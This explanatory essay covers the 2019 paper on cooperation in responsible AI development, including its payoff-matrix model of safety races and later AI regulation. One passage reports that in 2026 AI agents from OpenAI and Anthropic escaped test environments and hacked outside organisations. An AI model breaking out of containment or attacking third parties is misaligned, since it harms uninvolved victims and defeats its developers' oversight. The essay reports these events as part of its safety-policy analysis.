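# The 2019 OpenAI argument for cooperation on safety among AI developers

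## The 2019 paper, its authors and the terms it uses

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) argues that competition to release better systems sooner can lead companies developing artificial intelligence (AI) to spend less time and money on safety than they themselves would prefer. All three authors then worked for OpenAI, the San Francisco company that released ChatGPT three years later. They proposed that rivals cooperate on safety while still competing on everything else, and much of the paper is about what would give companies a reason to cooperate.

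### Publication and setting

Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield released the paper on 10 July 2019 as a preprint, which means they put it online without first going through journal review. Askell, the lead author, was a philosopher by training who worked on ethics and policy at OpenAI. She had written her doctoral thesis at New York University on infinite ethics (how to compare outcomes that contain infinitely much good or bad). Brundage had earlier led a long report on malicious uses of AI. Hadfield, a law professor at the University of Toronto, was working on new ways to regulate AI.

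OpenAI published a shorter blog post, *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019), on the same day. Askell, Brundage and Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, signed it, but Hadfield did not. The post is easier to read than the paper and adds two invented cases. In the first, a company knows it hasn't tested its strong image-recognition model properly in the real world, but releases it anyway because a competitor might take the market first. In the second, a company puts partly autonomous software on drones. The software's failure rate satisfies the regulator, but the feature that should explain its decisions gives misleading explanations, which the company intends mainly as reassurance. The regulators lack the expertise to notice, other companies do the same, and the problem comes to light only when there is a catastrophe.

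The post is also firmer than the paper. OpenAI wrote in the post that industry cooperation "will be instrumental" in making AI safe and beneficial, while Askell and colleagues wrote in the paper that it was "far from a foregone conclusion" that the problem would arise at all. The paper is the better guide to what they thought they had shown.

The authors were writing about commercial pressure on AI developers just as their employer, OpenAI, was taking on more of it. OpenAI had started in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In March 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" company, whose investors could earn at most a fixed multiple of their money, with anything beyond that going to the non-profit. On 22 July, twelve days after the paper came out, Microsoft announced that it would invest one billion dollars in OpenAI. The paper quotes an earlier promise by OpenAI that if a safety-conscious project that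 shared its values came close to building AGI first (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most human work), OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

Some of the paper's ideas came up in February in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope of keeping up with AI advances*. The three gave the interview on the day OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent passages of text. The company held back the full version for fear of misuse. Askell was pleased that people in AI policy had moved on from listing problems to looking for mechanisms, and cooperation was the first mechanism she mentioned. She also defended OpenAI's handling of GPT-2. She thought a company that withholds something should say so and explain its reasoning, so that even those who disagree can see roughly how it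 decided. The paper makes a similar claim, that companies have to be open about their intentions before rivals can trust them.

Brundage brought up collective action problems (defined below) when discussing the divide then common in AI policy between people who worried about present harms and those who worried about far-off ones. He called the distinction overblown and admitted he had helped spread it. He said both groups needed to know how to stop developers from undercutting one another, and that the answer would probably involve the same companies and policy steps. Clark talked about military arms races. He said that if AI researchers refused ever to speak to armed forces, they would be unable to pass on their ideas about safety when the United States and China started building autonomous drone swarms. The paper does not address that case. It deals with private companies and lists government-led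 development among the questions for later work.

Askell then took the argument to Harvard. The Berkman Klein Center's announcement of her 29 April talk, *Having our cake and eating it too* (2019), opens with the obvious objection: if competition makes AI developers cut corners on safety, why don't we see the same thing more often in other private markets? Askell and colleagues thought the most plausible answer was that in older industries, such as pharmaceuticals, regulation, lawsuits and customers have already made safety failures expensive for the firms that cause them. They thought this had not yet happened in AI. Askell gave another talk, *Responsible AI development as a collective action problem*, with nearly the same abstract.

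### Reception, and where the authors went

The paper drew little public attention that summer. VentureBeat (2019) mentioned it on the day of its release, in one paragraph near the end of a report on a conference appearance by two of OpenAI's founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The report closes with Brockman calling the company's work "a first step toward informing community norms". He may have meant the paper, or just as well the decision to hold back GPT-2, which he had earlier described as a dry run for "how you can not share". On the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site about how to do the most good, someone posted the abstract under the title *OpenAI put out a new safety paper*. The post has a score of 20 and a single comment, whose writer wondered why prizes for coordination between organisations were so rare and guessed that potential funders gain too little from them.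 Neither is a reply from a rival developer, the group whose cooperation the paper was about.

Clark left OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic, a competing AI company, with other former OpenAI employees. Askell joined Anthropic the same year as an employee, not a founder. Brundage stayed at OpenAI until October 2024, by which time he was its senior adviser on readiness for AGI. Hadfield continued as an academic and later moved from Toronto to Johns Hopkins University. For more than three years, the people who had signed the blog post worked for two competing companies, each of which had to guess how much the other was spending on safety. Anthropic's leaders came to favour their own answer to this problem, a "race to the top" in which one careful company can lead the others to improve.

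### The argument in brief

Companies have ordinary reasons to make their products safe. Customers pay less for dangerous goods, injured people sue, and regulators impose fines. Askell and colleagues argued that these reasons also apply to AI companies but seem to be weaker there. Safety work takes time, and a delay can mean losing a first-mover advantage, the extra gain for whoever develops a technology first. The first company can sign up users who will later find it a nuisance to switch, and it can get hold of scarce data and researchers. If one company cuts its safety work to go faster, its rivals become less likely to win, so they have a reason to cut theirs too. At the end of this race to the bottom on safety, the companies stand in about the same order as before but with riskier systems, and in the worst case even the winner barely benefits. Every company would have done better if they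 had all kept up their safety work, so each also has a reason to look for a way to make that happen. Askell and colleagues use a simple two-player game to identify five factors that make cooperation more attractive, and they end with four proposals for strengthening those factors.

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made a conceptual argument. They collected no data, ran no experiments and built no model that could be fitted to the behaviour of real companies. They drew on the economics of product safety and of patent races, and on examples from other industries. Economists had studied both subjects for decades, so the individual steps have decent support, but a conceptual argument cannot show whether those steps describe AI companies.

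"The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development" acknowledges that the first-mover advantage may not exist. A company that comes second can copy the leader's research, learn from its mistakes and wait to see what the regulator does, and some economists think that latecomers often do better. If being first is worth little, companies have little reason to neglect safety to get there. The paper therefore assumes at least a moderate first-mover advantage and describes the result as an analysis of "more pessimistic scenarios", not a forecast. A reader who doubts that being first is worth much can accept the reasoning and still think the problem is small, and the paper contains no evidence that would change their mind.

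Their second assumption, which they said they did not believe, was that companies care only about profit. They reasoned that other motives rarely make a company careless, so a company driven only by profit is the worst case and a sensible one to plan for. But they also warned that treating companies as pure profit-seekers can turn them into that. The caveat is odd for a paper about incentives, but fair, because much of the argument depends on what each company believes about the others.

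Askell and colleagues conclude by describing the paper as "the beginning of a program of research". They did not know whether the problem would still arise with more or fewer developers, or with other kinds of AI system. They also asked what role courts, governments and standards bodies should have, especially when the companies are in different countries, and what AI developers could learn from other industries.

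### The terms

A *collective action problem* is a situation in which everyone would gain if all cooperated, but each expects to do better by not cooperating. If one person in a seated concert audience stands up to see better, the people behind have to stand too, and soon everyone is standing with no better view than before. Askell and colleagues start from the philosopher Jon Elster's definition, which requires that not cooperating be better for each party whatever the others do. They loosen it slightly, requiring only that not cooperating seem better given what each party expects the others to do. So if a company skimps on safety only because it expects its rivals to, a good reason to expect otherwise might be enough to change its behaviour, without a new law or fine.

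Some of these problems benefit everyone else. Shops in a price war would all be better off if they stopped, but their customers benefit from the lower prices, and competition law exists partly to keep shops from agreeing to stop. A race to the bottom on safety is different because it harms the public as well as the companies.

In the paper, a company *cooperates* when it maintains an acceptable level of investment in responsible development and *defects* when it fails to. The terms come from game theory, but a company can defect unintentionally, by failing to foresee the consequences of investing very little in safety. Companies can also cooperate in this sense while competing for customers, just as two rival bakeries can both keep clean kitchens.

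One way for companies to hold each other to this is *self-regulation*, in which an industry sets and enforces rules for its own members. In the United States, for example, the film studios' trade association, not a government office, runs the age-rating system. Industries sometimes regulate themselves to keep the government from doing it, and their success varies a great deal. The paper's two main examples are an American chemical industry programme and the body that inspects American nuclear power plants, and its authors note that observers generally rate the nuclear one higher.

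The companies are supposed to cooperate on *responsible development*, which the authors define by two conditions. The risks of a system must be at a level that most people would consider tolerable, given how severe the harm could be, and most people would also have to consider the evidence behind the risk estimates good enough. A restaurant that has never poisoned anyone but never checks the temperature of its fridges might meet the first condition but fails the second. The authors add that the risk of harm that would be both catastrophic and irreversible must generally be very low. The harms include accidents, misuse, and what they call structural risks, where a technology does damage by changing the conditions around it, for example by putting large numbers of people out of work. A responsible company tests for these harms while it is building a system and before it releases one, and must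 be willing to delay the release or drop the project.

Askell and colleagues acknowledge that responsibility of this kind comes in degrees, but they treat it as a yes-or-no matter, saying only that this is useful for their purposes. It seems to be useful because it gives each company in their game two options, to develop responsibly or not, which makes the game easy to analyse. They later concede that real companies invest in safety to varying degrees, and that outsiders may be unable to tell whether a company has kept an agreement. The phrase "most people" is also a difficulty, because it is hard to establish how much risk from AI most people would tolerate. Two companies could therefore honestly disagree about where the line is, and each could come to believe that the other had crossed it.

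An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in the price. The paper's example is Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. The possible fault put the cars' buyers at risk, but also pedestrians and other drivers, who had bought nothing from Volkswagen and so could not respond by taking their business elsewhere. Unless a court or regulator makes it pay for such harm, a company has too little reason to spend money on protecting these people, even if it has no competitors.

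## Why markets, liability and regulation may not secure enough safety

Askell and colleagues drew on the economics of product safety for the idea that customers, courts and regulators push companies towards safety. As OpenAI pointed out in its blog post, few people would pay much for a car without working brakes.

Under ideal conditions, a company has exactly as much incentive to invest in safety as it should. Suppose better brakes would add $50 to the cost of a car and prevent $80 worth of harm to the average driver. A driver who knows this will pay up to $80 extra for them, so the company makes money by fitting them. If they cost $100, an informed driver would not pay for them, and the money would do more good elsewhere. The company therefore keeps spending on safety until another dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Economists call this level of spending socially optimal, and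 it usually leaves some risk in place.

For market pressure to make a product safer, the company has to know how dangerous the product is. Buyers also have to know, either before they buy or from what happens to earlier buyers, and act on it. The company must also expect to deal with the same customers and regulators for years, or a bad reputation won't hurt it much. Where buyers lack information, courts can make companies pay for the harm they cause, and regulators can require them to disclose risks or meet a minimum standard. Askell and colleagues gave five reasons why AI companies might escape much of this pressure.

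### Five reasons AI may be different

People who buy an AI system usually can't tell how safe it is, and even its developers struggle to explain why a neural network (the kind of program behind most modern AI) produced a given answer. If buyers can't tell a careful company's product from a careless one's, they won't pay more for it, so the careful company isn't rewarded for its extra work. Buyers could wait to see which systems fail, but those failures would hurt people, and waiting doesn't help if the first one is catastrophic.

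Companies and regulators may not know whether a system is safe either. A neural network accepts so many possible inputs that nobody can try them all, so a company can sincerely believe that a dangerous system is safe. An equally uninformed regulator may be too strict or too lax. This worry is easier to take seriously now than in 2019. In the summer of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*, both companies disclosed that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, had broken out of test environments and hacked other organisations. Test environments are meant to contain whatever happens inside them, so both companies had evidently overrated theirs.

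Those hacks also illustrate harm to third parties. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's model Claude attacked three organisations. The victims hadn't bought the systems that harmed them, just as the pedestrians put at risk by Volkswagen's possible brake fault hadn't bought the cars. The agents were still being tested, so buyers hadn't yet had a chance to object.

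Askell and colleagues had less dramatic examples in mind. A court might buy software that estimates how risky it is to release people before trial, but the accused suffer from its mistakes. If AI-generated content makes everyone trust online sources a little less, it would be hard to hold any one company responsible for the harm. Liability also works less well for very large harms, because a company can't pay out more than it has. To a company worth $10 billion, a disaster that costs $100 billion is no worse financially than one that costs $10 billion, so it has too little reason to guard against the larger one.

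The paper's fullest example is facial recognition. Microsoft had warned that people could use the technology to invade privacy or suppress political speech. A company might well prefer to build a system that nobody can misuse in this way, but if it isn't legally liable for the misuse, the safeguards may cost it more than they bring in. Microsoft therefore called for regulation that would require companies to reduce these risks. This fits the paper's claim that companies can want more safety than the market rewards, though a large company may also favor rules that smaller rivals find hard to meet.

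Good regulation is hard to write, however. The regulator needs a detailed understanding of the technology, and bad rules can discourage innovation or even make the public less safe. AI companies can also move abroad fairly easily, so countries might compete to offer the loosest rules, though the paper notes in a footnote that research has sometimes found such competition leads to stricter rules instead. Automated systems can also go wrong faster than people can step in, as trading algorithms have done in stock market "flash crashes".

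Their last reason is the speed of AI development. Customers and courts mostly react after something has gone wrong. A company that suddenly had tools for cyberattack and defence ten years ahead of everyone else's could profit from them without pleasing any customers, and courts could punish it only if they still worked well enough to enforce a judgment. Askell and colleagues treated such a sudden leap as a hypothesis. They thought that fast but steady progress could cause similar problems, and that safeguards before release, such as industry self-regulation or international oversight, might then be more effective than lawsuits afterwards.

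I find the point about third parties the most secure of the five, because it holds even if everyone is well informed.

The point about sudden leaps is the most speculative. None of the five points depends on competition, so a company with no rivals would have the same weak incentives.

### What being first is worth

Competition weakens these incentives further if the first company to build a system earns more than the second, and the second more than the third. The paper calls this a "winner takes more" race. Safety work may also speed a company up, but the paper claims that other spending does so more.

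Askell and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether companies benefit from being first. Lieberman and Montgomery (1988) described how a pioneer can protect its position, for instance with patents or secrecy, but Markides and Geroski (2004) and Querbes and Frenken (2017) argued that the advantages of arriving late are often greater. Google, for example, was not the first search engine. None of this work was about companies building advanced AI, so we can't tell from it which pattern they will follow.

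The paper's argument covers races that end, such as a race for a patent, and *perpetual races*, in which companies compete to stay ahead and none wins permanently. It applies to perpetual races provided that being first is worth something, several companies are close together and no leader has become entrenched. The distance between companies matters because one far in front has less to gain by trading safety for speed. The paper cites a 2010 study by Breitmoser and colleagues, which found that perpetual races tend to produce one dominant leader. If that happened in AI, the pressure on safety might ease, but the leader's monopoly would be a concern.

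It hadn't happened by mid-2026. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted how often a new model took first place on its capabilities index, which combines more than 50 tests. OpenAI's GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. After that, 17 more models had taken the lead by June 2026, and they held it for a median of about seven weeks. The longest of these leads, by OpenAI's o1, lasted 98 days.

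The count makes the race look somewhat closer than it was. Epoch AI treats any rise in the top score as a change of leader, even one well within the margin of error. GPT-5 Pro replaced GPT-5 with a score of 150.5 against 150.0, although the uncertainty range for each ran from about 147 to at least 156. Both are OpenAI models, as are o1-mini and its replacement o1, which together kept the company in front for 194 days. Epoch AI also acknowledges that developers can tune models to do well on particular tests. Still, Anthropic and Google have both taken the lead from OpenAI, which supports the paper's picture of several close competitors.

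A company that delayed a typical leading model by seven weeks for more safety testing could lose its whole time at the top. That would be expensive if customers who arrive during those weeks tend to stay, but neither the lead nor the delay matters much if they move to whichever model is best that month. The argument depends on which of these is true, and the index can't settle that because it measures only test scores.

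### Why drug companies don't race to the bottom

Drug companies also make money by getting to market early, yet they don't routinely sell untested drugs. The paper's explanation is that older industries already pay for their safety failures. This keeps competition from pushing safety below a minimum level. In the United States, a company has to satisfy the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective before selling it, so skipping the trials wouldn't get the drug to market any sooner. OpenAI noted that the whole airline industry also benefits from strict oversight, because governments investigate accidents in detail.

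In a footnote, Askell and colleagues admit there could be other explanations. Building a big lead may not be the best strategy in a technology race, or some unidentified factor may make cutting safety unattractive. Either could also be true of AI, in which case the problem would be smaller than they feared. They don't test their explanation against these alternatives. Their explanation implies that AI companies should behave more like drug companies once the law makes carelessness expensive. In 2019, however, they saw little law aimed at AI.

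### AI law at the end of 2026

That premise is now out of date, most clearly in the European Union. The EU's AI Act includes rules for general-purpose models, which people can use for many different tasks. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). In September a Commission spokesman said the Commission could also recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

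The Commission has so far used these powers cautiously. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the summer's hacks. In December Bloomberg reported, from unnamed sources, that it planned formal proceedings against both companies, though a spokesperson would confirm only the requests. It is also unclear whether the Act covers these hacks. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, and these agents were still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, a Commission official told reporters that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model gets out and affects the EU market. If the companies contest that reading, the courts may have to decide.

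The United States still has no comprehensive federal AI law, so some states have written their own. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers (those with more than $500 million in annual revenue) to publish a safety framework, and developers to report serious safety incidents, normally within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315, most of which takes effect the same day, imposes similar duties. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first American law to make large developers hire independent auditors every year. The audits begin in 2028.

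These laws do more to fill gaps in information than to raise the cost of causing harm. Auditors can see things that customers can't, and regulators can learn from incident reports what has gone wrong elsewhere. But before the RAISE Act took effect, New York cut the Act's maximum penalties by 90 per cent, so a company now risks at most $1 million the first time it breaks the law and $3 million after that, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. For a company with $500 million in revenue, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of a year's sales, while the EU's 3 per cent would be $15 million. The New York law also doesn't let injured people sue under it, according to Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*. And an AI developer, unlike a drug company, can still reach the market sooner by testing less, as long as it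 follows the framework it wrote.

The fear that companies would move to escape regulation looks weaker than it did in 2019. The RAISE Act covers models that companies develop, deploy or operate even partly in New York, wherever their headquarters are (National Law Review, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The EU is likewise questioning two Californian companies. To avoid such rules, a company would have to stop serving customers in those places as well as move its offices. Matt Schruers, the head of a technology trade group, warned that some services might withdraw from states with difficult rules (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). He was mainly concerned about smaller businesses, though, and the heaviest duties in New York and Illinois fall on large ones.

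Political opposition has been a bigger obstacle than relocation. A Utah bill requiring large developers to publish safety plans passed a House committee without dissent, then died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). Colorado replaced its 2024 AI law with a weaker one after Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued, before any court had ruled. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) covers that case and the FRONTIER Act, the main bill in Congress. As introduced in July 2026, the act would have stopped states from adding their own duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November one of its two sponsors outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand.

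## When it pays a developer to cooperate: the paper's payoff matrix

When the law lets companies decide how much safety work to do, each company's decision depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Askell and colleagues analysed that decision with a payoff matrix, a table showing how well each player does in every possible outcome. They wrote the payoffs as letters, so the numbers below are illustrations.

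Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, are building similar AI systems. Each can cooperate on safety or defect. In each cell of the matrix, Alder's payoff comes first and Birch's second.

| | Birch cooperates | Birch defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alder cooperates** | a, a (6, 6) | b, c (0, 8) |
| **Alder defects** | c, b (8, 0) | d, d (2, 2) |

If both cooperate, each gets 6 points (*a*). If both defect, they race to the bottom and each gets 2 (*d*). If only Alder cooperates, it pays for the safety work and falls behind, so it gets 0 (*b*) while Birch gets 8 (*c*). The points stand for everything a company cares about, including sales, accidents and its dislike of risk.

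Alder has to choose without knowing what Birch will do. Let *p* be the probability, in Alder's view, that Birch will cooperate. Askell and colleagues assume that it is rational for Alder to cooperate when

p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

The left side is what Alder can expect from cooperating, and the right side is what it can expect from defecting. If Alder thinks Birch is as likely to cooperate as not, cooperating is worth 3 points on average and defecting is worth 5. If Alder is certain that Birch will cooperate, cooperating is worth 6 points and defecting is worth 8. If it is certain that Birch will defect, cooperating is worth 0 and defecting is worth 2. Defecting is worth 2 points more in every case. Birch faces the same choice, so both defect and get 2 points each, when they could have had 6 each by cooperating.

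### The trust threshold

Rearranging the rule gives the lowest value of *p* at which cooperating becomes worthwhile. This is the trust threshold:

p > (d − b) / (a − b − c + d)

The top of the fraction, d − b, is what Alder loses by cooperating when Birch defects. The bottom is that loss plus a − c, which is what Alder gains by cooperating when Birch also cooperates. If the possible loss and gain are equal, Alder needs to think Birch is more likely than not to cooperate. If the loss is twice the gain, Alder needs to think the chance that Birch will cooperate is more than two-thirds.

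The formula works only when the denominator is positive. In the table above it is zero, because Alder does 2 points worse by cooperating even if Birch cooperates too. No amount of trust in Birch would change Alder's decision unless the payoffs changed first.

### The five factors

Askell and colleagues listed five factors that make cooperation more attractive. High Trust means a higher *p*, and each of the other four changes one of the payoffs. The table below shows three of these changes, applied one after another.

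| Change | Factor | a | b | c | d | Alder cooperates if *p* is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 6 | 0 | 8 | 2 | never high enough |
| Cut *c* to 5 | Low Advantage | 6 | 0 | 5 | 2 | above 2/3 |
| Raise *b* to 1 | Low Exposure | 6 | 1 | 5 | 2 | above 1/2 |
| Cut *d* to 1 | Shared Downside | 6 | 1 | 5 | 1 | above 0 |

*Low Advantage* means that a company gains little by defecting while its rival cooperates. OpenAI's blog post gave the example of USB connectors. A manufacturer that departs from the standard gains little because its product won't plug into most devices. In the Alder and Birch example, a penalty of 3 points cuts *c* from 8 to 5, and cooperation becomes worthwhile if Alder is more than two-thirds sure of Birch. A penalty of only 1 point would leave *c* at 7, still above the 6 that Alder gets by cooperating, so Alder would still defect.

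The USB penalty also depends on everyone else keeping to the standard, so *c* falls in the example and *d* doesn't, but a government fine hits every company that defects. A 3-point fine would cut *c* to 5 and *d* to −1, and Alder would then do better by cooperating whatever Birch did. Askell and colleagues credit regulation and liability with both Low Advantage and Shared Downside for this reason. The USB comparison also makes cooperation on AI safety look easier than it is. An incompatible plug automatically hurts its maker, whereas a poorly tested AI model may work perfectly well with everyone else's software, so somebody has to create the penalty.

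*Low Exposure* means that a company loses little if it cooperates and its rival doesn't. Raising *b* from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from two-thirds to a half. OpenAI's example was lead-free solder. Electronics manufacturers had to stop using lead solder to sell in the European Union, so a manufacturer that complied had little to fear from one that didn't. The solder rule is arguably just as good an example of Low Advantage, since a manufacturer that kept using lead lost access to the EU market.

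*Shared Downside* means that everyone does badly if everyone defects. OpenAI pointed to the American nuclear industry, which set up its own inspection body after the Three Mile Island accident. If *d* is cut from 2 to 1, Alder gets the same payoff against a defecting Birch whether it cooperates or defects, so any chance that Birch will cooperate is enough to make cooperating Alder's better choice. A company's *d* might also fall without an accident, if it learns that it had underestimated the damage from a careless race.

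*Shared Upside* means a larger reward when both cooperate. Raising *a* from 6 to 9 in the starting table would have the same effect on the threshold as cutting *c* from 8 to 5. OpenAI's example was Risk Salon, a series of events where people who work on fraud and compliance at different companies compare notes. Risk Salon shows that rivals can share useful information, but a company gives up much less by talking about fraud than by delaying a product.

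Jervis (1978) gave a very similar list in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, a political science paper about states whose efforts to make themselves safer leave other states feeling less safe. He argued that cooperation becomes more likely as mutual cooperation brings larger gains, being exploited does less harm, exploiting others brings smaller gains, mutual defection does more harm, and each side more strongly expects the other to cooperate. Askell and colleagues don't cite him, though they do cite later work on trust between states by the political scientist Andrew Kydd.

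Jervis thought the fear of being exploited mattered most. A hunter who will starve if he doesn't eat today may chase a rabbit alone, even if he would rather share a stag and trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated can wait and see what the other side does. Supporters and opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb disagreed about *b*. Opponents thought the United States was safe enough to let the Soviet Union take a lead, while supporters thought a Soviet lead would make catastrophe almost certain. An AI company that believes it could recover from losing one product cycle is in a much better position to cooperate than one that expects a single lost cycle to ruin it.

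### A slip in the paper's footnotes

Askell and colleagues seem to have swapped two letters in footnote 43, where they write that the first company's incentive to cooperate increases as its *c* rises and its *b* falls, which is backwards. Each letter in their table names a cell, so *b* always means that the first company cooperates and the second defects. This is the worst outcome for the first company but the one that tempts the second to defect. They handle this correctly in the list of factors and in footnote 42, which contains the rule. When *c* is 5, Alder cooperates if it is two-thirds sure that Birch will, but raising *c* back to 8 would mean that Alder never cooperates.

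The directions in footnote 43 would be right for the second company, so the footnote may use the first company's labels for the second company's case. The mistake doesn't affect the paper's argument.

The same footnote contains a subtler problem. Askell and colleagues write that more trust always increases the incentive to cooperate, except in an *anti-coordination game*, where each player wants to do the opposite of the other. Suppose one careless company is a danger but two would be a disaster, so that *b* is 3 in the starting table. Alder would then cooperate only if it thought Birch probably wouldn't, with *p* below a third. But trust can backfire outside such games too. If *b* were 1 in the starting table, defecting would always be best, by 1 point against a defecting Birch and by 2 against a cooperating one, so more trust would increase the incentive to defect. More trust increases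 the incentive to cooperate only when the denominator of the threshold formula is positive.

### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The starting table is a *prisoner's dilemma*, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Once *c* falls to 5, it becomes a *stag hunt*. In the original story, which Jervis takes from Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one of them runs after a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter would most like to share the stag, so a hunter leaves out of fear that someone else will, not out of greed.

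In the stag hunt, both cooperating and both defecting are stable, because neither player gains by changing course alone. The players need only enough confidence in each other to cooperate, which is the better outcome for both. Askell and colleagues note that anything that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve a stag hunt, but not the other way round. The distinction is also why they loosened Elster's definition of a collective action problem, which would have excluded two companies that both want to be careful but defect out of fear.

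People who discuss AI often assume that developers face a prisoner's dilemma, a harsher game than the stag hunt. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a writer on the forum LessWrong disputes the familiar argument that nobody can stop building advanced AI because somebody else would build it anyway. The philosopher Brian Skyrms had complained more generally, in *The Stag Hunt*, that social philosophers paid too little attention to the stag hunt compared with the prisoner's dilemma.

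The game AI companies are playing depends on whether a company does better by winning through cutting safety or by racing when everyone is careful. In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) modeled this choice for two countries that can develop AGI at a normal pace or at a faster, riskier one. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to be first, but it exposes both countries to the expected harm from a possible catastrophe. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the expected gain from speed is larger than that harm, and in a game like the stag hunt if it is smaller.

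With their payoffs, the 2019 formula gives a trust threshold equal to the gain from speed divided by the shared loss. Suppose being first is worth 80 points more than being second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 70 per cent. The gain from speed is then 16 points. If each country would lose 32 points on average in a catastrophe, each should hold back when it is more than 50 per cent sure that the other will. If each would lose 10 points, neither should hold back, however much it trusts the other.

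Abraham and colleagues modelled governments, which bear most of the damage done in their own countries. Companies often leave others to bear the damage they cause, and these externalities push them towards the prisoner's dilemma. Rivals can also disagree about the size of the risk. If Birch thinks the danger is negligible, Birch is in a prisoner's dilemma and will defect. Alder may think the danger is grave and want to cooperate, but if it knows Birch's view, it has no reason to expect Birch to cooperate and will probably defect too.

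### How trust builds and collapses

Askell and colleagues described trust and incentives as reinforcing each other. If a new rule cuts *c* for both companies and both know it, Alder has more reason to cooperate. Alder also knows that Birch has more reason to cooperate, so its estimate of *p* rises too. Transparency can start the process by raising trust first, because a company that shows its rivals what it is spending on safety gives them a reason to raise *p*.

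The same process can also reduce confidence. Suppose the threshold is two-thirds and both companies are 70 per cent sure of each other. Birch then releases a model without its usual safety report, perhaps because someone was late finishing it. Alder's confidence drops to 60 per cent, so it defects. Birch sees this and defects too. Each company falls from 6 points to 2, although neither wanted to leave the arrangement. Jervis pointed out that voicing a suspicion can have the same effect. If one hunter says he doubts the others, they worry that he is about to leave, and their worry gives him more reason to go. Askell and colleagues therefore warned against needlessly adversarial talk about AI development.

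They wrote that a company has low exposure if it thinks unreciprocated cooperation would do little damage, or is unlikely, or both. But *p* already represents that likelihood in the formula. Counting it again in *b* would overstate the effect of trust, so it is better to leave it out of *b*.

A spiral can end, but how it ends seems to depend on what each side knows. In *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, a review of models of conflict, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) explain that public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap the two sides in conflict. Where the players have limited memory, conflict recurs in cycles. This is an argument for AI companies to explain a missing safety report promptly, because Birch's rivals can't correct a false impression if Birch doesn't know they have it.

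### Repeated play and fast progress

Companies face this choice with every model they release, so Askell and colleagues thought a single-round game was more likely to make readers too pessimistic about cooperation than too optimistic. The political scientist Robert Axelrod (2000) explained that players who don't know when a game will end have a reason to cooperate now so that others will cooperate later. One simple strategy, Tit for Tat, starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

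The effect on the trust threshold can be large. In the starting table, defecting always wins when the game is played once. If each round has a two-in-three chance of being followed by another, the game lasts three rounds on average. Alder can either defect every time or use a "grim trigger", cooperating until Birch defects and then defecting for good. If Birch also uses the trigger, Alder averages 18 points by using it and 12 by always defecting (8 in the first round and 2 in each of the next two). If Birch always defects, Alder averages 4 points with the trigger and 6 by always defecting. These totals make a stag hunt, as Askell and colleagues suggested repetition might, with a threshold of one quarter. The same calculation for games of other lengths gives these results.

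| Average number of rounds | Alder cooperates if it is surer of Birch than |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 6% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 1.5 or fewer | cooperating never pays |

Very fast progress moves companies down this table. If one company could gain a lead that its rivals would never close, nobody could punish it for cutting corners on the way, and the race would be close to a single-round game. Askell and colleagues thought the same might be true of fast but steady progress.

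Abraham and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with a model in which AGI might arrive in any round and end the game. Cooperation was easier to sustain when arrival in any given round was unlikely, because the ordinary returns from careful development then had time to add up. A known finishing date is worse still for cooperation in a standard prisoner's dilemma. Both sides defect in the last round because there are no later rounds to protect. Since they know this, they have no reason to cooperate in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. However, Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding risks that accumulate along the way could create conditions for cooperation.

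A round lasts as long as it takes rivals to notice a defection and respond, so AI companies may get few rounds even though the leading models have changed places every few weeks since 2024. If companies expect the race to last three more years and can discover within a year that a rival has neglected safety, they have three rounds and a threshold of 25 per cent. If the discovery takes two years, they have one and a half rounds, and cooperating is never in their interest. Better monitoring could therefore encourage cooperation as much as a slower race would.

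### What the game leaves out

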